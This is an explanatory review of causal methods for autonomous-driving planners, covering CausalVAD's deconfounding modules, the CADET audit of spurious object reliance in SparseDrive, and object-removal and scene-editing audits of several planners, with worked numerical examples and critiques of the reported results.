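The perception module corrects the scores that decide what an object is. It takes a query q with D entries, the K prototypes z₁ to z_K, and the original class scores L_obs:

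w = softmax( q·z₁/√D, …, q·z_K/√D )

L_bias = Σₖ wₖ · bₖ

L_final = L_obs − λ · L_bias

The weights w add up to 1 and are largest for the prototypes most similar to the query. Each bₖ is a learned vector that estimates how much context k inflates each class's score. The network also learns λ, which has a separate value for each class because context may distort pedestrian scores more than car scores.

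Here is an example with invented figures. A traffic cone stands beside a stroller, and the detector has mistaken it for a pedestrian. The dictionary has two prototypes, one typical of pavements with strollers and one typical of open road. (Real prototypes have no such labels.) The query has four entries, and its products with the two prototypes are 4 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose the network has learned that the first context adds 2 points to the pedestrian score and the second adds none, and that λ for pedestrians is 0.8. Then

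L_bias(pedestrian) = 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0 = 1.76

λ · L_bias(pedestrian) = 0.8 × 1.76 = 1.41

| Class | Score before | Subtracted | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| Traffic cone | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The traffic cone now has the higher score. A person in plain view with a pedestrian score of 5 would keep 3.59 points and still be classified as a pedestrian. But a half-hidden person who scored 2 would be classified as a traffic cone, even though the stroller was useful evidence in that case. So the subtraction helps only if context misleads the detector more often than it informs it.

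On nuScenes, CausalVAD raised mean average precision (a standard detection score out of 100) from 27.37 to 30.46 for objects and from 48.62 to 50.97 for map elements.

### The interaction module

The interaction module changes the queries themselves before they reach the next stage. For a query S and a dictionary Z, it computes

C = attention( S, Z )

G = σ( MLP( S, C ) )

S_clean = S − G ⊙ C

The attention layer builds C by mixing the prototypes according to their similarity to S, so C estimates the part of the query that comes from context. A small network (the MLP) then outputs a gate G with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry, and ⊙ multiplies G and C entry by entry. The gate is meant to keep the module from removing too much.

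CausalVAD uses this module four times. Before prediction, it cleans the object queries with the map dictionary and the map queries with the object dictionary. Before planning, it cleans the agent queries with the map dictionary and the map queries with the agent dictionary. In the intersection example, this is meant to remove from a braking car's query the information that the car is at an intersection.

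Tang and colleagues illustrate the module with a bus cutting in from the next lane. VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD on which they built CausalVAD, attends to the straight lane and misses the bus. Suppose the query for the bus has an entry of 3.0 for keeping to its lane and 0.4 for moving sideways. If the context part is (2.8, 0.1) and the gate is (0.9, 0.2), the cleaned query is

(3.0 − 0.9 × 2.8, 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1) = (0.48, 0.38)

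In this example, whose numbers are also invented, the sideways-motion signal has grown from about an eighth of the lane-keeping signal to about four fifths, so the planner is more likely to respond. In the real scene, CausalVAD shifted its attention to the bus and planned to slow down.

It isn't obvious why training should use the modules this way. CausalVAD's loss is the same as VAD's and doesn't reward causal behaviour. If a shortcut fits the recordings, the network can lower its loss by keeping the shortcut and learning a λ or a gate close to zero. Freezing the dictionary blocks only one way to switch off the subtraction. The learned values of λ and G would show how much the finished planner subtracts, but Tang and colleagues don't report them.

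### Results on recorded driving

The main test was open-loop planning on nuScenes. Tang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two modules.

| Planner | L2 error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny | 0.74 | 0.44% |
| With perception module only | 0.63 | 0.26% |
| With interaction module only | 0.57 | 0.19% |
| CausalVAD (both modules) | 0.54 | 0.11% |

The full planner reduces L2 error by 27% and collisions by 75%. When each module was used alone, the interaction module did better than the perception module on both measures, although Tang and colleagues consider the perception module particularly good at preventing collisions.

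The VAD-tiny figures come from Tang and colleagues' own reimplementation. The original paper, *VAD* (2023), reports 0.78 metres and 0.38%, which would make the reductions 31% and 71%, so the choice of baseline doesn't matter much. ORION, a planner based on a vision-language model, has an error of 0.34 metres in their table, although they describe 0.54 metres as the lowest of any method they compared. ORION's collision rate is higher than CausalVAD's, at 0.37%.

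Either less reliance on spurious correlations or better perception could explain the improvement. CausalVAD detects objects more accurately than VAD-tiny and predicts the movements of other road users with less error (0.72 metres compared with 0.87). Both would help any planner.

The experiments with the dictionary are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Roughly halving its size raised L2 error to 0.58 metres, roughly doubling it gave 0.56, and two other clustering algorithms gave 0.53 and 0.54. Tang and colleagues take the small effect of the clustering algorithm as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that the content of the dictionary matters less than the extra layers added with it. A dictionary of random vectors would help separate these explanations, but they didn't try one.

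The comparison of straight driving with turns is closer to the causal claim. Most of nuScenes is straight driving, so a planner can do well by treating "go straight" as the default. VAD-tiny's L2 error was 0.75 metres on straight stretches and 1.07 on turns. CausalVAD's was 0.55 and 0.69, so its error on turns was lower than VAD-tiny's on straight roads. The gap between the two kinds of driving shrank from 0.32 to 0.14 metres, which is what one would expect if the planner depended less on the default. (The overall errors of 0.74 and 0.54 metres are slightly lower than both of the figures they should average, so the split probably uses a somewhat different calculation.)

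The collision rate, by contrast, fell by only about a third on turns, from 0.29% to 0.19%, compared with three quarters overall. Most of the reduction in collisions must therefore have come from straight driving, where the default is usually right.

### Adding noise to the queries

Tang and colleagues also tested the links between the stages directly by adding random noise to either the agent queries or the map queries and measuring how much the plan deteriorated.

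| Noise | L2 error, VAD-tiny | L2 error, CausalVAD | Collisions, VAD-tiny | Collisions, CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Agent queries, 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.65% | 0.14% |
| Agent queries, 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.87% | 0.38% |
| Map queries, 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.44% | 0.10% |
| Map queries, 0.9 | 2.35 | 0.86 | 2.37% | 0.49% |

CausalVAD is more stable than VAD-tiny under noise, especially map noise. With the strongest map noise, CausalVAD's error grows by 0.32 metres and VAD-tiny's by 1.61 metres. Tang and colleagues say this "quantitatively proves" that their method has cut the spurious links.

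That conclusion is too strong. Noise in the agent queries damages real information about other cars along with any shortcut, and a planner that ignored other cars completely would get a perfect score for stability. Random noise also doesn't resemble any particular context, so it's unclear why subtracting contexts should protect against it. The test shows that CausalVAD tolerates corrupted signals better, which is valuable, but it doesn't show which links the planner still uses. Tang and colleagues also fed the planner false speeds and tested it in simulation, and it again outperformed VAD-tiny.

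To test whether the method depends on VAD's design, CausalVAD also adds the modules to SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner, which plans in parallel with its other tasks rather than after them. L2 error fell from 0.58 to 0.53 metres and the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.06%. In a version that alternates between the tasks, L2 error fell from 0.62 to 0.55 metres and the collision rate from 0.10% to 0.07%. The method seems to transfer, but the gains are much smaller than with VAD-tiny. A fall from 0.08% to 0.06% is two collisions in 10,000, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

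### Why not use dropout?

Dropout is far simpler than a dictionary and four interaction modules, but Tang and colleagues reject it because it hides features at random and so discards valid speed cues along with the shortcut. Their modules are supposed to subtract only the components that match a prototype. They also prefer their method to altering the training scenes, for example by changing the weather, because that approach depends on how realistic and varied the simulator is.

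The objection is weaker against PlanTF's dropout, which masks only a few chosen measurements. Tang and colleagues don't compare CausalVAD with any form of dropout, so there is no experimental evidence that their method works better.

A better argument for CausalVAD is that engineers don't have to name the shortcut, because clustering might pick up a correlation they hadn't thought of. CausalVAD's dictionary also has no prototypes for the car's own motion, the shortcut that dropout usually targets, so a designer could reasonably use both methods.

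### The same idea in trajectory prediction

*Beyond Patterns* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies backdoor adjustment to trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go. In the paper's example, vehicles in the training data often accelerate through crosswalks, so a conventional model predicts acceleration for a vehicle that is about to stop.

They treat the road map as a confounder because it shapes both a vehicle's past path and its future one. CausalVAD gets its contexts by clustering, but this method generates them. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, produces n variants of the encoded map. The predictor g then combines its forecasts for all of them:

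Ỹ = Σᵢ g( X, sᵢ, T ) · (1/n)

X is the vehicle's past path, sᵢ is one variant of the map, and T describes the surrounding traffic. The diffusion model is trained first, then frozen while the whole predictor is trained. The equal weights of 1/n are a simplification, since the backdoor formula weights each context by its actual frequency.

A second step is meant to remove whatever the model would have predicted from the surrounding traffic alone. The method replaces the vehicle's past path with zeros, predicts again, and subtracts the result from the first prediction. But surrounding traffic is also a real cause of what a vehicle does, and the causal graph in *Beyond Patterns* includes an arrow for it. For example, when a car stops because the one ahead has stopped, it is responding to information that this step is meant to discount.

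On nuScenes, the model makes five predictions for each vehicle, and the best of them is 1.17 metres from the real path on average. The closest competitor, NEST, averaged 1.18 metres. When Wang and colleagues blanked out 40% of the input frames, their model's error rose to 1.26 metres and NEST's to 1.37.

Without the causal modules, the error was 1.59 metres. Wang and colleagues also gave that version a simpler decoder, so the causal modules' effect can't be separated from the decoder's. Several ordinary predictors in their comparison have errors below 1.3 metres without causal modules, so the stripped-down version was probably a weak baseline.

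Guo and colleagues raise an objection that applies to both CausalVAD and *Beyond Patterns*. Both methods look for confounders in features that a network has learned from the driving data, without an outside standard for deciding what can physically affect the car.

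## Auditing a finished planner through its object queries: CADET

CADET uses geometry as its external standard. A mailbox on the pavement won't move into the car's path, regardless of how drivers in the recordings behaved near it. If removing the mailbox's query changes the planner's path, Guo and colleagues count that as spurious reliance. The audit needs no labels, only access to the planner's queries and output path.

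### Removing one object at a time

The audit starts with an ordinary run, in which the planner turns its queries Q and ego status e into a path. For each object i, the audit then replaces that object's query with a neutral one, such as the average query, and runs the planner again with everything else unchanged. The distance between the two paths is the planner's reliance on the object:

rᵢ = ‖ f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e) ‖

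To put objects on a common scale, the audit divides each result by the largest one in the same scene:

Iᵢ = rᵢ / (largest r in the scene)

If removing the car ahead moves the path by 2 metres, removing a mailbox moves it by 1.5 and removing a tree moves it by 0.1, their influences are 1, 0.75 and 0.05.

Influence measures how much the planner depends on an object, but not whether it should. In the synthetic scenes Guo and colleagues use to check their method, the average influence is 0.76 for vehicles in the car's path or cutting into it and 0.84 for mailboxes. Any cut-off low enough to flag the typical mailbox also flags many vehicles.

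### Whether the object could matter

CADET separates the two with a physics prior, a number ρ between 0 and 1 that estimates how plausibly an object could affect the driving decision:

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

- c is the detector's confidence in the object.
- π is the object's overlap with the strip of road the car is about to drive through, including where the object is heading over the next moments.
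- τ measures urgency. It equals 1 − TTC/T_max, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where TTC is the time to collision and T_max is a cut-off. An object that will never meet the car has an infinite time to collision, so its τ is 0.
- ω is a weight for the object's class, and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

In an invented example, T_max is 6 seconds and ω is 1. A car ahead has a confidence of 0.9, an overlap of 0.8 and a time to collision of 3 seconds, so its prior is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A cyclist riding in from the side overlaps the strip by only 0.2 but is 1.5 seconds from a collision, which makes τ 0.75. With a confidence of 0.8, the cyclist's prior is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The small overlap doesn't lower this prior, because the calculation uses the larger of π and τ. A van parked in a side street has no overlap and no collision course, so its prior is 0.

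The prior depends on where an object is and how it moves, not on how often it appeared near braking drivers. Mailboxes would score close to 0 even if they stood beside every residential street in the training data. The prior does miss some cases, and it inherits any mistake the detector makes about an object's position or speed.

### The combined score

An object is suspicious when the planner depends on it and physics gives no reason for that dependence. CADET multiplies the two signals and adds a third:

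score = I · (1 − ρ) · (1 + λσ)

The stability term σ measures how much an object's influence varies between environments, such as sun, rain and night, and λ sets how much that variation counts. A real cause should matter in all of them, while some shortcuts hold only in one. The audit flags an object if its score exceeds 0.5, but a gate sets the score to 0 whenever the prior is 0.6 or more, so that the audit never flags a plausible cause.

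The average values from the synthetic scenes show how this works. The stability term was inactive in those scenes, so σ is 0.

| Object | Influence I | Prior ρ | I · (1 − ρ) | Score after gate | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0 | No |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |

The billboard is also a planted shortcut, with no physical reason to affect the planner, yet its average score is half the threshold for being flagged. The planner in these scenes brakes for billboards only when it is sunny, so averaging over all weather dilutes the effect. Guo and colleagues count 255 cases of spurious reliance, of which 204 are mailboxes, leaving 51 of the 171 billboards. If those 51 account for all of the billboards' influence, their average is about 0.84, and the audit would flag a typical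 one. Because the audit scores each object in its own scene, it can catch billboards that a tester looking only at category averages would miss.

The gate has little effect in this example, because the vehicle's score was already 0.17 before the gate set it to 0. More generally, influence can't exceed 1, so without the stability term an object with a prior of 0.5 or more can't score above 0.5, and a gate at 0.6 never changes a decision. This arithmetic probably explains why Guo and colleagues found that moving the gate anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 left their results essentially unchanged. They attribute the result to real causes having priors well above that range, but the average priors for vehicles and pedestrians are 0.78 and 0.82. The factor (1 − ρ) already keeps scores low for objects with high priors, so the gate becomes useful only when the stability term pushes scores up.

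### A test with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows which of a real planner's dependencies are spurious, so real recordings can't show whether the audit finds the right ones. Guo and colleagues therefore built SpurGen, a set of 400 synthetic scenes in which they decided in advance which dependencies would be spurious. The scenes contain only objects with positions, speeds, classes and detection confidences, without images. They are split almost evenly between sun, rain and night.

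Each scene has a road user in the car's path, a vehicle cutting in from the side and one to five trees. A billboard appears in 40% of scenes and a mailbox in half of them. An artificial planner brakes for road users on a collision course and for vehicles entering its lane. It also has two planted shortcuts, braking for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in the sun.

Some details make the test harder. The mailbox occasionally stands near the edge of the lane, where its prior is higher. The planner is also more careful about pedestrians at night and cut-in vehicles in the rain, so a change in behaviour between environments doesn't always indicate a shortcut.

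The results are averages over five random versions of the benchmark. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, recall is the share of shortcuts that the method flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with the most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Physics alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
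| Full score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

About 265 of the 1,790 objects are shortcuts. At these rates, the full score catches roughly 236 of them and raises about 12 false alarms. Influence alone catches a few more but raises around 470 false alarms, mostly for vehicles and pedestrians the planner was right to brake for. Physics alone raises about 1,000, because it flags every tree whether or not the planner reacts to it. A fourth method, which looks for influence that varies between environments, had an F1 of only 0.14.

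The full score still misses mailboxes close to the lane and shortcuts that the planner uses only weakly. It also sometimes wrongly flags a slow, distant vehicle that is about to cut in, because the prior doesn't yet detect the danger.

This is good evidence that combining influence with physics works better than using either alone, but weaker evidence that the audit can recognise real shortcuts, because the benchmark and the prior define causes in much the same way. The artificial planner's legitimate reasons to brake are low time to collision and entry into the lane, and the prior is built from time to collision and overlap with the lane. No object in SpurGen matters for any other reason, so the prior is rarely wrong about what should affect driving. The noise test adds noise to positions, speeds and confidences but doesn't change that agreement.

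### What each signal adds

Guo and colleagues ran a separate experiment to isolate the three signals, with 2,000 artificial objects in four equal groups. Real causes had high influence and high priors. Global shortcuts had high influence and priors near 0. Local shortcuts, which hold only in some environments, had high influence, middling priors and high variation. The fourth group had low influence.

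| Signals | Precision | Recall, global shortcuts | Recall, local shortcuts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.660 | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.774 |
| Influence and physics | 0.988 | 0.818 | 0.194 | 0.669 |
| Influence, physics and stability | 0.971 | 0.892 | 0.766 | 0.894 |

Adding physics nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lowers the overall F1 because the audit then misses four out of five local shortcuts. For example, a local shortcut with an influence of 0.8 and a prior of 0.45 scores 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, just under the threshold. If λσ is 0.3, the stability term raises the score to 0.57 and the audit flags the shortcut.

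The stability term requires observations of the same object in several environments, but one recorded frame shows it in only one. The term had no effect on SpurGen for this reason, and the audit of a real planner also worked frame by frame. So the version of CADET that has run on real driving corresponds to the middle row of the table. It should still catch shortcuts like the sunny billboard, whose prior is 0, but it would probably miss a local shortcut involving something closer to the car's path.

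### The audit of SparseDrive

The real planner was SparseDrive, which CausalVAD's designers also used to test their modules. Guo and colleagues froze a publicly available trained version with 86 million parameters. SparseDrive's planning stage uses the 50 objects with the highest detection confidence. For each of these objects with a confidence above 0.25, the audit set the object's feature vector to zero and reran the planning stage. It ran the earlier stages only once per frame, so the whole audit takes minutes on one 16 GB graphics card.

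The audit covered 4,016 queries in 81 frames from a small subset of nuScenes. The dataset's labelled frames are half a second apart (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*), so 81 frames amount to about 40 seconds of driving. Many of the queries must represent the same few dozen objects repeatedly.

The audit also cleared SparseDrive's memory of the last three frames before each new frame, to keep the frames independent. *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that L2 error rises from 0.61 to 0.77 metres when the planning stage can't attend to past frames. The unmodified planner's error in the audit was 0.89 metres, although the different set of frames may explain part of the gap. Without a memory of its own motion, a planner may rely more on surrounding traffic to judge how fast it should go, so the audit's figures may not describe SparseDrive in normal use.

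Reliance in this audit is the relative change in the path when one object disappears.

| Objects | Average change in the plan |
|---|---|
| Causal (prior of 0.6 or more) | 0.046 |
| Irrelevant (prior below 0.2) | 0.005 |
| The most influential irrelevant object in each frame | 0.048 |

For example, if the car plans to travel 30 metres in the next three seconds and removing an object changes only the car's speed, a change of 0.046 moves the last waypoint by about 1.4 metres. A change of 0.005 moves it by 15 centimetres.

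The first two rows give a ratio of 9.5 (before rounding), and Guo and colleagues conclude that SparseDrive is predominantly causal. The labels "causal" and "irrelevant" come from the prior, since the true labels are unknown. With that caveat, the ratio is reassuring because a typical object that could affect the car matters far more to the plan than one that couldn't.

But the ratio compares effects per object, and the combined effect also depends on how many objects of each kind there are. The audit covered about 50 objects per frame. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 were irrelevant and two were causal. The irrelevant objects' effects would total 40 × 0.005 = 0.20, compared with 2 × 0.046 = 0.09 for the causal ones. These totals are only a rough guide, because the effects of removing objects one at a time don't necessarily add up. Still, a plan can depend considerably on irrelevant objects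 even when the ratio per object is high.

### A maximum compared with an average

The audit's most striking claim is that a single irrelevant object can move the plan as much as a real cause. This claim is based on two similar averages, 0.048 and 0.046. The first covers only the most influential irrelevant object in each frame, while the second covers all causal objects, including those that barely mattered.

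This comparison is biased towards the irrelevant objects, because the largest of many values will be well above their average even if none of them is unusual. Suppose again that a frame has 40 irrelevant objects, and that their influences follow an exponential distribution (many small values and a few large ones) with an average of 0.005. The largest would then be about 0.021 on average, less than half the observed 0.048. On these assumptions, some irrelevant objects stand out, but a large part of their apparent match with real causes comes from picking the maximum.

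It would be fairer to look only at frames that contain a causal object and measure how often an irrelevant object outweighs it.

The maximum is relevant to safety because one irrelevant object can make a car brake unnecessarily, and a shift of nearly 5% in the path could matter. The audit supports the claim that such shifts occur, but it doesn't show that SparseDrive treats irrelevant objects and real causes alike, even in the frames where the shifts occur.

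A second comparison has a similar problem. The flagged objects have an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.047 for causal objects in the same calculation, and Guo and colleagues call this a direct sign of causal confusion. But the audit flags an object only if its influence is more than half of the largest in its frame, while causal objects are included whatever their influence. Flagged objects would therefore have the higher average in many planners that have no serious shortcut. A better comparison group would be causal objects that also exceed half of the frame's maximum.

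SparseDrive's path selection could also produce some of the large shifts. It proposes six paths for the current navigation command, rules out those it expects to end in a collision, and picks the one with the highest score. If two paths have almost the same score, removing a distant parked car might change which one it picks, and the plan would jump even though the car had hardly any effect on the scores. The audit compares only the chosen paths, so it can't distinguish such a jump from a strong dependence on the car.

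### Influence relative to the frame

Another problem is that dividing by the largest change in the scene gives at least one object in every frame an influence of 1, however little the plan moved.

On a quiet street with three parked cars well away from the planned path, removing each one might move the plan by 4, 2 and 1 millimetres. The first car has an influence of 1 and a prior of 0, so the audit flags it. In another frame, the planner might brake hard for a vehicle ahead. Removing that vehicle moves the plan by 5 metres, and removing a parked van moves it by 2 metres. The van's influence is 0.4, so the audit doesn't flag it, although its effect is 500 times that of the first parked car.

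The synthetic tests suggest that this matters. On an artificial planner that depended only weakly on its shortcuts, the full score's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.61. On one that responded more strongly to real causes, its F1 was 0.75. One would expect both results if large legitimate reactions push a shortcut's relative influence below the threshold. The full score still outperformed the other methods tested on both planners.

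It also affects how to interpret the number of flags on SparseDrive. The audit flagged 1.63 objects per frame, compared with 2.26 for influence alone, so the prior protected more than a quarter of the objects that influence alone would have flagged. But the remaining flags aren't necessarily serious shortcuts, since a frame with no causal objects will nearly always produce at least one flag. Requiring a minimum change in the plan, in metres, would remove the trivial cases, and the audit already measures that change.

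### What the queries leave out

CADET can only test objects that have a query. The nuScenes detection task covers 10 of the dataset's 23 labelled classes, according to Caesar and colleagues, and *FrustumFormer* (2023) lists the 10: car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, pedestrian, motorcycle, bicycle, barrier and traffic cone. Mailboxes, billboards and buildings aren't on the list, so the audit of SparseDrive could not test for the shortcuts planted in SpurGen, or for Guo and colleagues' example of a building façade that a planner might wrongly learn to brake for. It tested only whether the planner depends on the wrong road users, barriers and cones, and it didn't remove map elements.

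A billboard can still affect SparseDrive's plan, as can anything else in the front camera's view. This is because Sun and colleagues start the query for the car itself from an average of that camera's features, partly so that the planner can respond to obstacles the detector doesn't recognise.

This second route also affects the measurements for objects that do have queries. When the audit sets the query of the car ahead to zero, that car is still in the front camera's image, and the planner may still respond to it, which would make its measured influence too low. A parked car behind or beside the planner's own car isn't in that image, so its measurement doesn't have this problem. Causal objects are mostly in front, so the 0.046 could understate how much SparseDrive depends on real causes, and the comparison with 0.048 could be more misleading than the sampling problem alone suggests. Removing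 a car from both routes, or testing a billboard at all, requires changing the camera image.

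## Auditing by changing the scene a planner sees

To audit a planner by editing its scene, a tester only has to give the planner the edited scene and read the path it outputs. This works whether or not the planner has object queries, so one set of edited scenes can test several planners. The difficulty is changing one thing while keeping the rest of the scene believable.

### Deleting irrelevant road users

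Such edits are easy when a model receives a list of objects instead of images. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied motion forecasting models, which use a map and a list of tracked road users to predict where a vehicle will go. In this study, the vehicle was the car that recorded the data, so the task was close to planning.

Roelofs and colleagues had five people watch each 20-second recording and mark every road user that influenced the driver. A road user counted as causal if even one person marked it, yet only 13% qualified on average. Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the others, which should leave the correct path unchanged.

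Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. For a model called MultiPath++, deletion barely raised the average error, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error fell in 43% of scenes, and those gains offset the losses elsewhere. To stop them cancelling out, Roelofs and colleagues averaged the size of the change in each scene:

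change = (1/n) · Σᵢ | error after deletionᵢ − error beforeᵢ |

By this measure, MultiPath++'s error changed by 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of its original size. Across six versions of three models, the change ranged from 25% to 38%.

These percentages are weak evidence about the effect of any single irrelevant road user, because the test deletes about seven in eight road users at once. Deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were causal ones in the scene produced an average change of 0.051 metres, compared with 0.145 metres for deleting the causal ones. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest that deleting so many at once may have a larger effect because nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data, so a model could do badly on them without having learned a shortcut.

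The labels also omit some relevant cars. In a queue of five cars, labellers marked only the car directly ahead, although braking at the front of the queue eventually affects everyone behind. Deleting the "irrelevant" cars therefore removed some useful information.

The same edit also works as a training method. Randomly dropping stationary road users during training cut one model's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and its error from 0.900 to 0.819.

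### Erasing objects from camera images

For an end-to-end planner, the tester has to erase the object from the camera image. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) automated this in *What Do They See?* with a method called Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA). They tested Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from NVIDIA. A VLA processes images and text, often writes out its reasoning, and outputs a path.

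1. From each of 210 nuScenes scenes, the procedure takes the front-camera frame with the most objects.
2. A detector finds the objects, and a segmentation model traces their outlines.
3. Google's Gemini image editor erases one object and fills the gap with plausible background. Doing this for each object in turn gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.
4. Alpamayo plans a path from both images in each pair.

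Alpamayo's output varies randomly, so the method samples several paths from each image and averages their positions at each future moment t. If p̄ₜ is that averaged position, the trajectory shift is

AD = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original) ‖

AD stands for average deviation. The formula looks like L2 error, but it compares the planner with itself instead of with a human driver.

| Object removed | Number | Average shift (m) | Ranked first in its scene |
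|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 9 times (19.1%) |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | never |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 30 times (16.4%) |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 41 times (7.7%) |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 48 times (7.9%) |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 78 times (5.0%) |

Buses and trucks matter most, but they also take up a lot of the image. The top-ranked object in a scene covers 38,706 pixels on average, and the second-ranked object covers 13,932. Erasing a bus both clears the road and replaces much of the picture, and the shift combines the two effects. Traffic lights are more informative because they are small and still outrank cars. Fire hydrants come second on average, but there are only 17 of them.

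Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.758 metres on average, and removing a green one shifted it by 0.229 metres. Panda and colleagues suggest that a car waiting at a red light has a more constrained path to begin with. A simpler explanation is that removing a red light removes a reason to wait, while a car at a green light was already free to go. The comparison covers only the 119 lights whose colour the software could identify, and scenes with red lights differ from scenes with green ones in other ways.

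Some rankings made no sense. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed outranked one stepping into the car's path, and a ball-shaped fixture beside the road outranked someone crossing it. Panda and colleagues write that such cases seem to be typical. One of their reasons is that removing an object brought Alpamayo's best path closer to the human's for 49.3% of objects. But small shifts of the path in random directions would also bring it closer about half the time. Like CADET's influence scores, the ranking also puts some object first in every scene, and the order changed considerably when they repeated the test with other random seeds.

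The test conditions may explain some of the odd results. Panda and colleagues set the input from every camera except the front one to zero and gave Alpamayo a single still image. This isolates the edit, but it means the rankings were measured with most of Alpamayo's usual visual information missing. For example, a still image doesn't show which way a pedestrian is walking, so somebody who has just crossed can look much like somebody about to cross.

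Image editors also make mistakes. *SparseWAM* (2026), which edits driving scenes for a similar purpose, warns that an edit can fail silently by leaving part of the object visible or altering other road users. Two people checked every edited image in that study. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edits to roadside camera images, the GPT Image 2 editor succeeded in 90.0% of removals but only 76.7% of insertions. Adding a hazard is harder than erasing one because an inserted vehicle needs the right lane, size, heading and lighting.

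Even with perfect edits, a shift in metres needs a reference value to be meaningful. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes objects to test a model's written reasoning and compares each shift with the one caused by blanking the cameras.

### Moving objects and turning the car

Removing an object can show that it affects the plan, but not that the planner responds to it sensibly. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) therefore also moved objects when they tested PlanT 2.0, a different planner from PlanTF. PlanT 2.0 learned to imitate a rule-based expert in the CARLA simulator. It receives an exact list of surrounding objects, so testers can edit its scenes without altering images.

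In one scene, the planner steered around roadworks in its lane. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, it still steered as if they were in its own. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign, it didn't react to the sign. If they had only removed the cones, they would have learned that the planner depends on a real obstacle, but not that it ignores where the obstacle is.

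They also turned the planner's own car in four scenes where an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to go around. With the car turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The expert starts to steer around an obstacle only when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned car nearly always means it is safe to go. As with the brake light, the planner had learned to treat an effect of the expert's decision as a reason for it.

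Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the planner's faults to a lack of variety in CARLA's obstacles and in the expert's driving. Their hand-edited scenes show that these faults exist but don't measure how common they are.

### Comparing attention with removal

Removing objects one at a time takes a separate run for each. Attention weights, which set how much of each input a network mixes into its output, take much less computation because a single run produces them for every object. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) tested whether these weights could replace removal, using PlanT 2.0 and more than 80,000 simulated scenes.

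They first measured each object's relevance by removing it:

R = max( Δv / 2.0 , ADE / 1.5 )

Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second, and ADE is the average change in the planned path in metres. The object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. The two constants, 2.0 m/s and 1.5 metres, are a noise floor. PlanT 2.0's output changes slightly when the same objects are listed in a different order, and 99% of those changes fall below these values. If removing a car ahead raises the planned speed by 4 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 metres, R is max(2, 0.2) = 2, so the car is relevant.

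Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then ranked the objects by attention, looked for the first sharp drop in the ranking, and flagged everything above it. They tried three ways of combining weights from the network's layers. The table gives figures for simple addition, which found the most relevant objects.

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
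| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Recall and precision here refer to finding relevant objects, not shortcuts as in CADET's tests. Even these figures overstate performance, because recall and precision are reported at different cut-offs, each chosen to favour that measure.

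Attention usually picks out the vehicle directly ahead. On a straight single-lane road, only that vehicle is likely to matter, so recall is high. But removing it changes little if it is far away or moving just as fast, and nearly three quarters of the flags are wrong. When two objects are relevant, attention finds about half of them. In one intersection scene, it focused on a car ahead that was leaving the junction and missed another that was crossing the planner's path.

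The noise floor of 2 m/s, about 7 km/h, is high enough to affect the precision figures. A car that makes the planner slow down by 5 km/h counts as irrelevant, so some of the objects counted as attention's false alarms may have a real but modest influence. The floor can't explain the low recall, since the missed objects all had effects above it.

### Two cars that block the same turn

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez treat removal as the causal reference, but removal can miss causes too. Suppose a planner has to turn left at a T-junction and two cars are approaching, each close enough to make the turn unsafe. If a tester removes either car alone, the planner still waits for the other, so the audit classifies both cars as irrelevant, although they are the only reason the planner is waiting.

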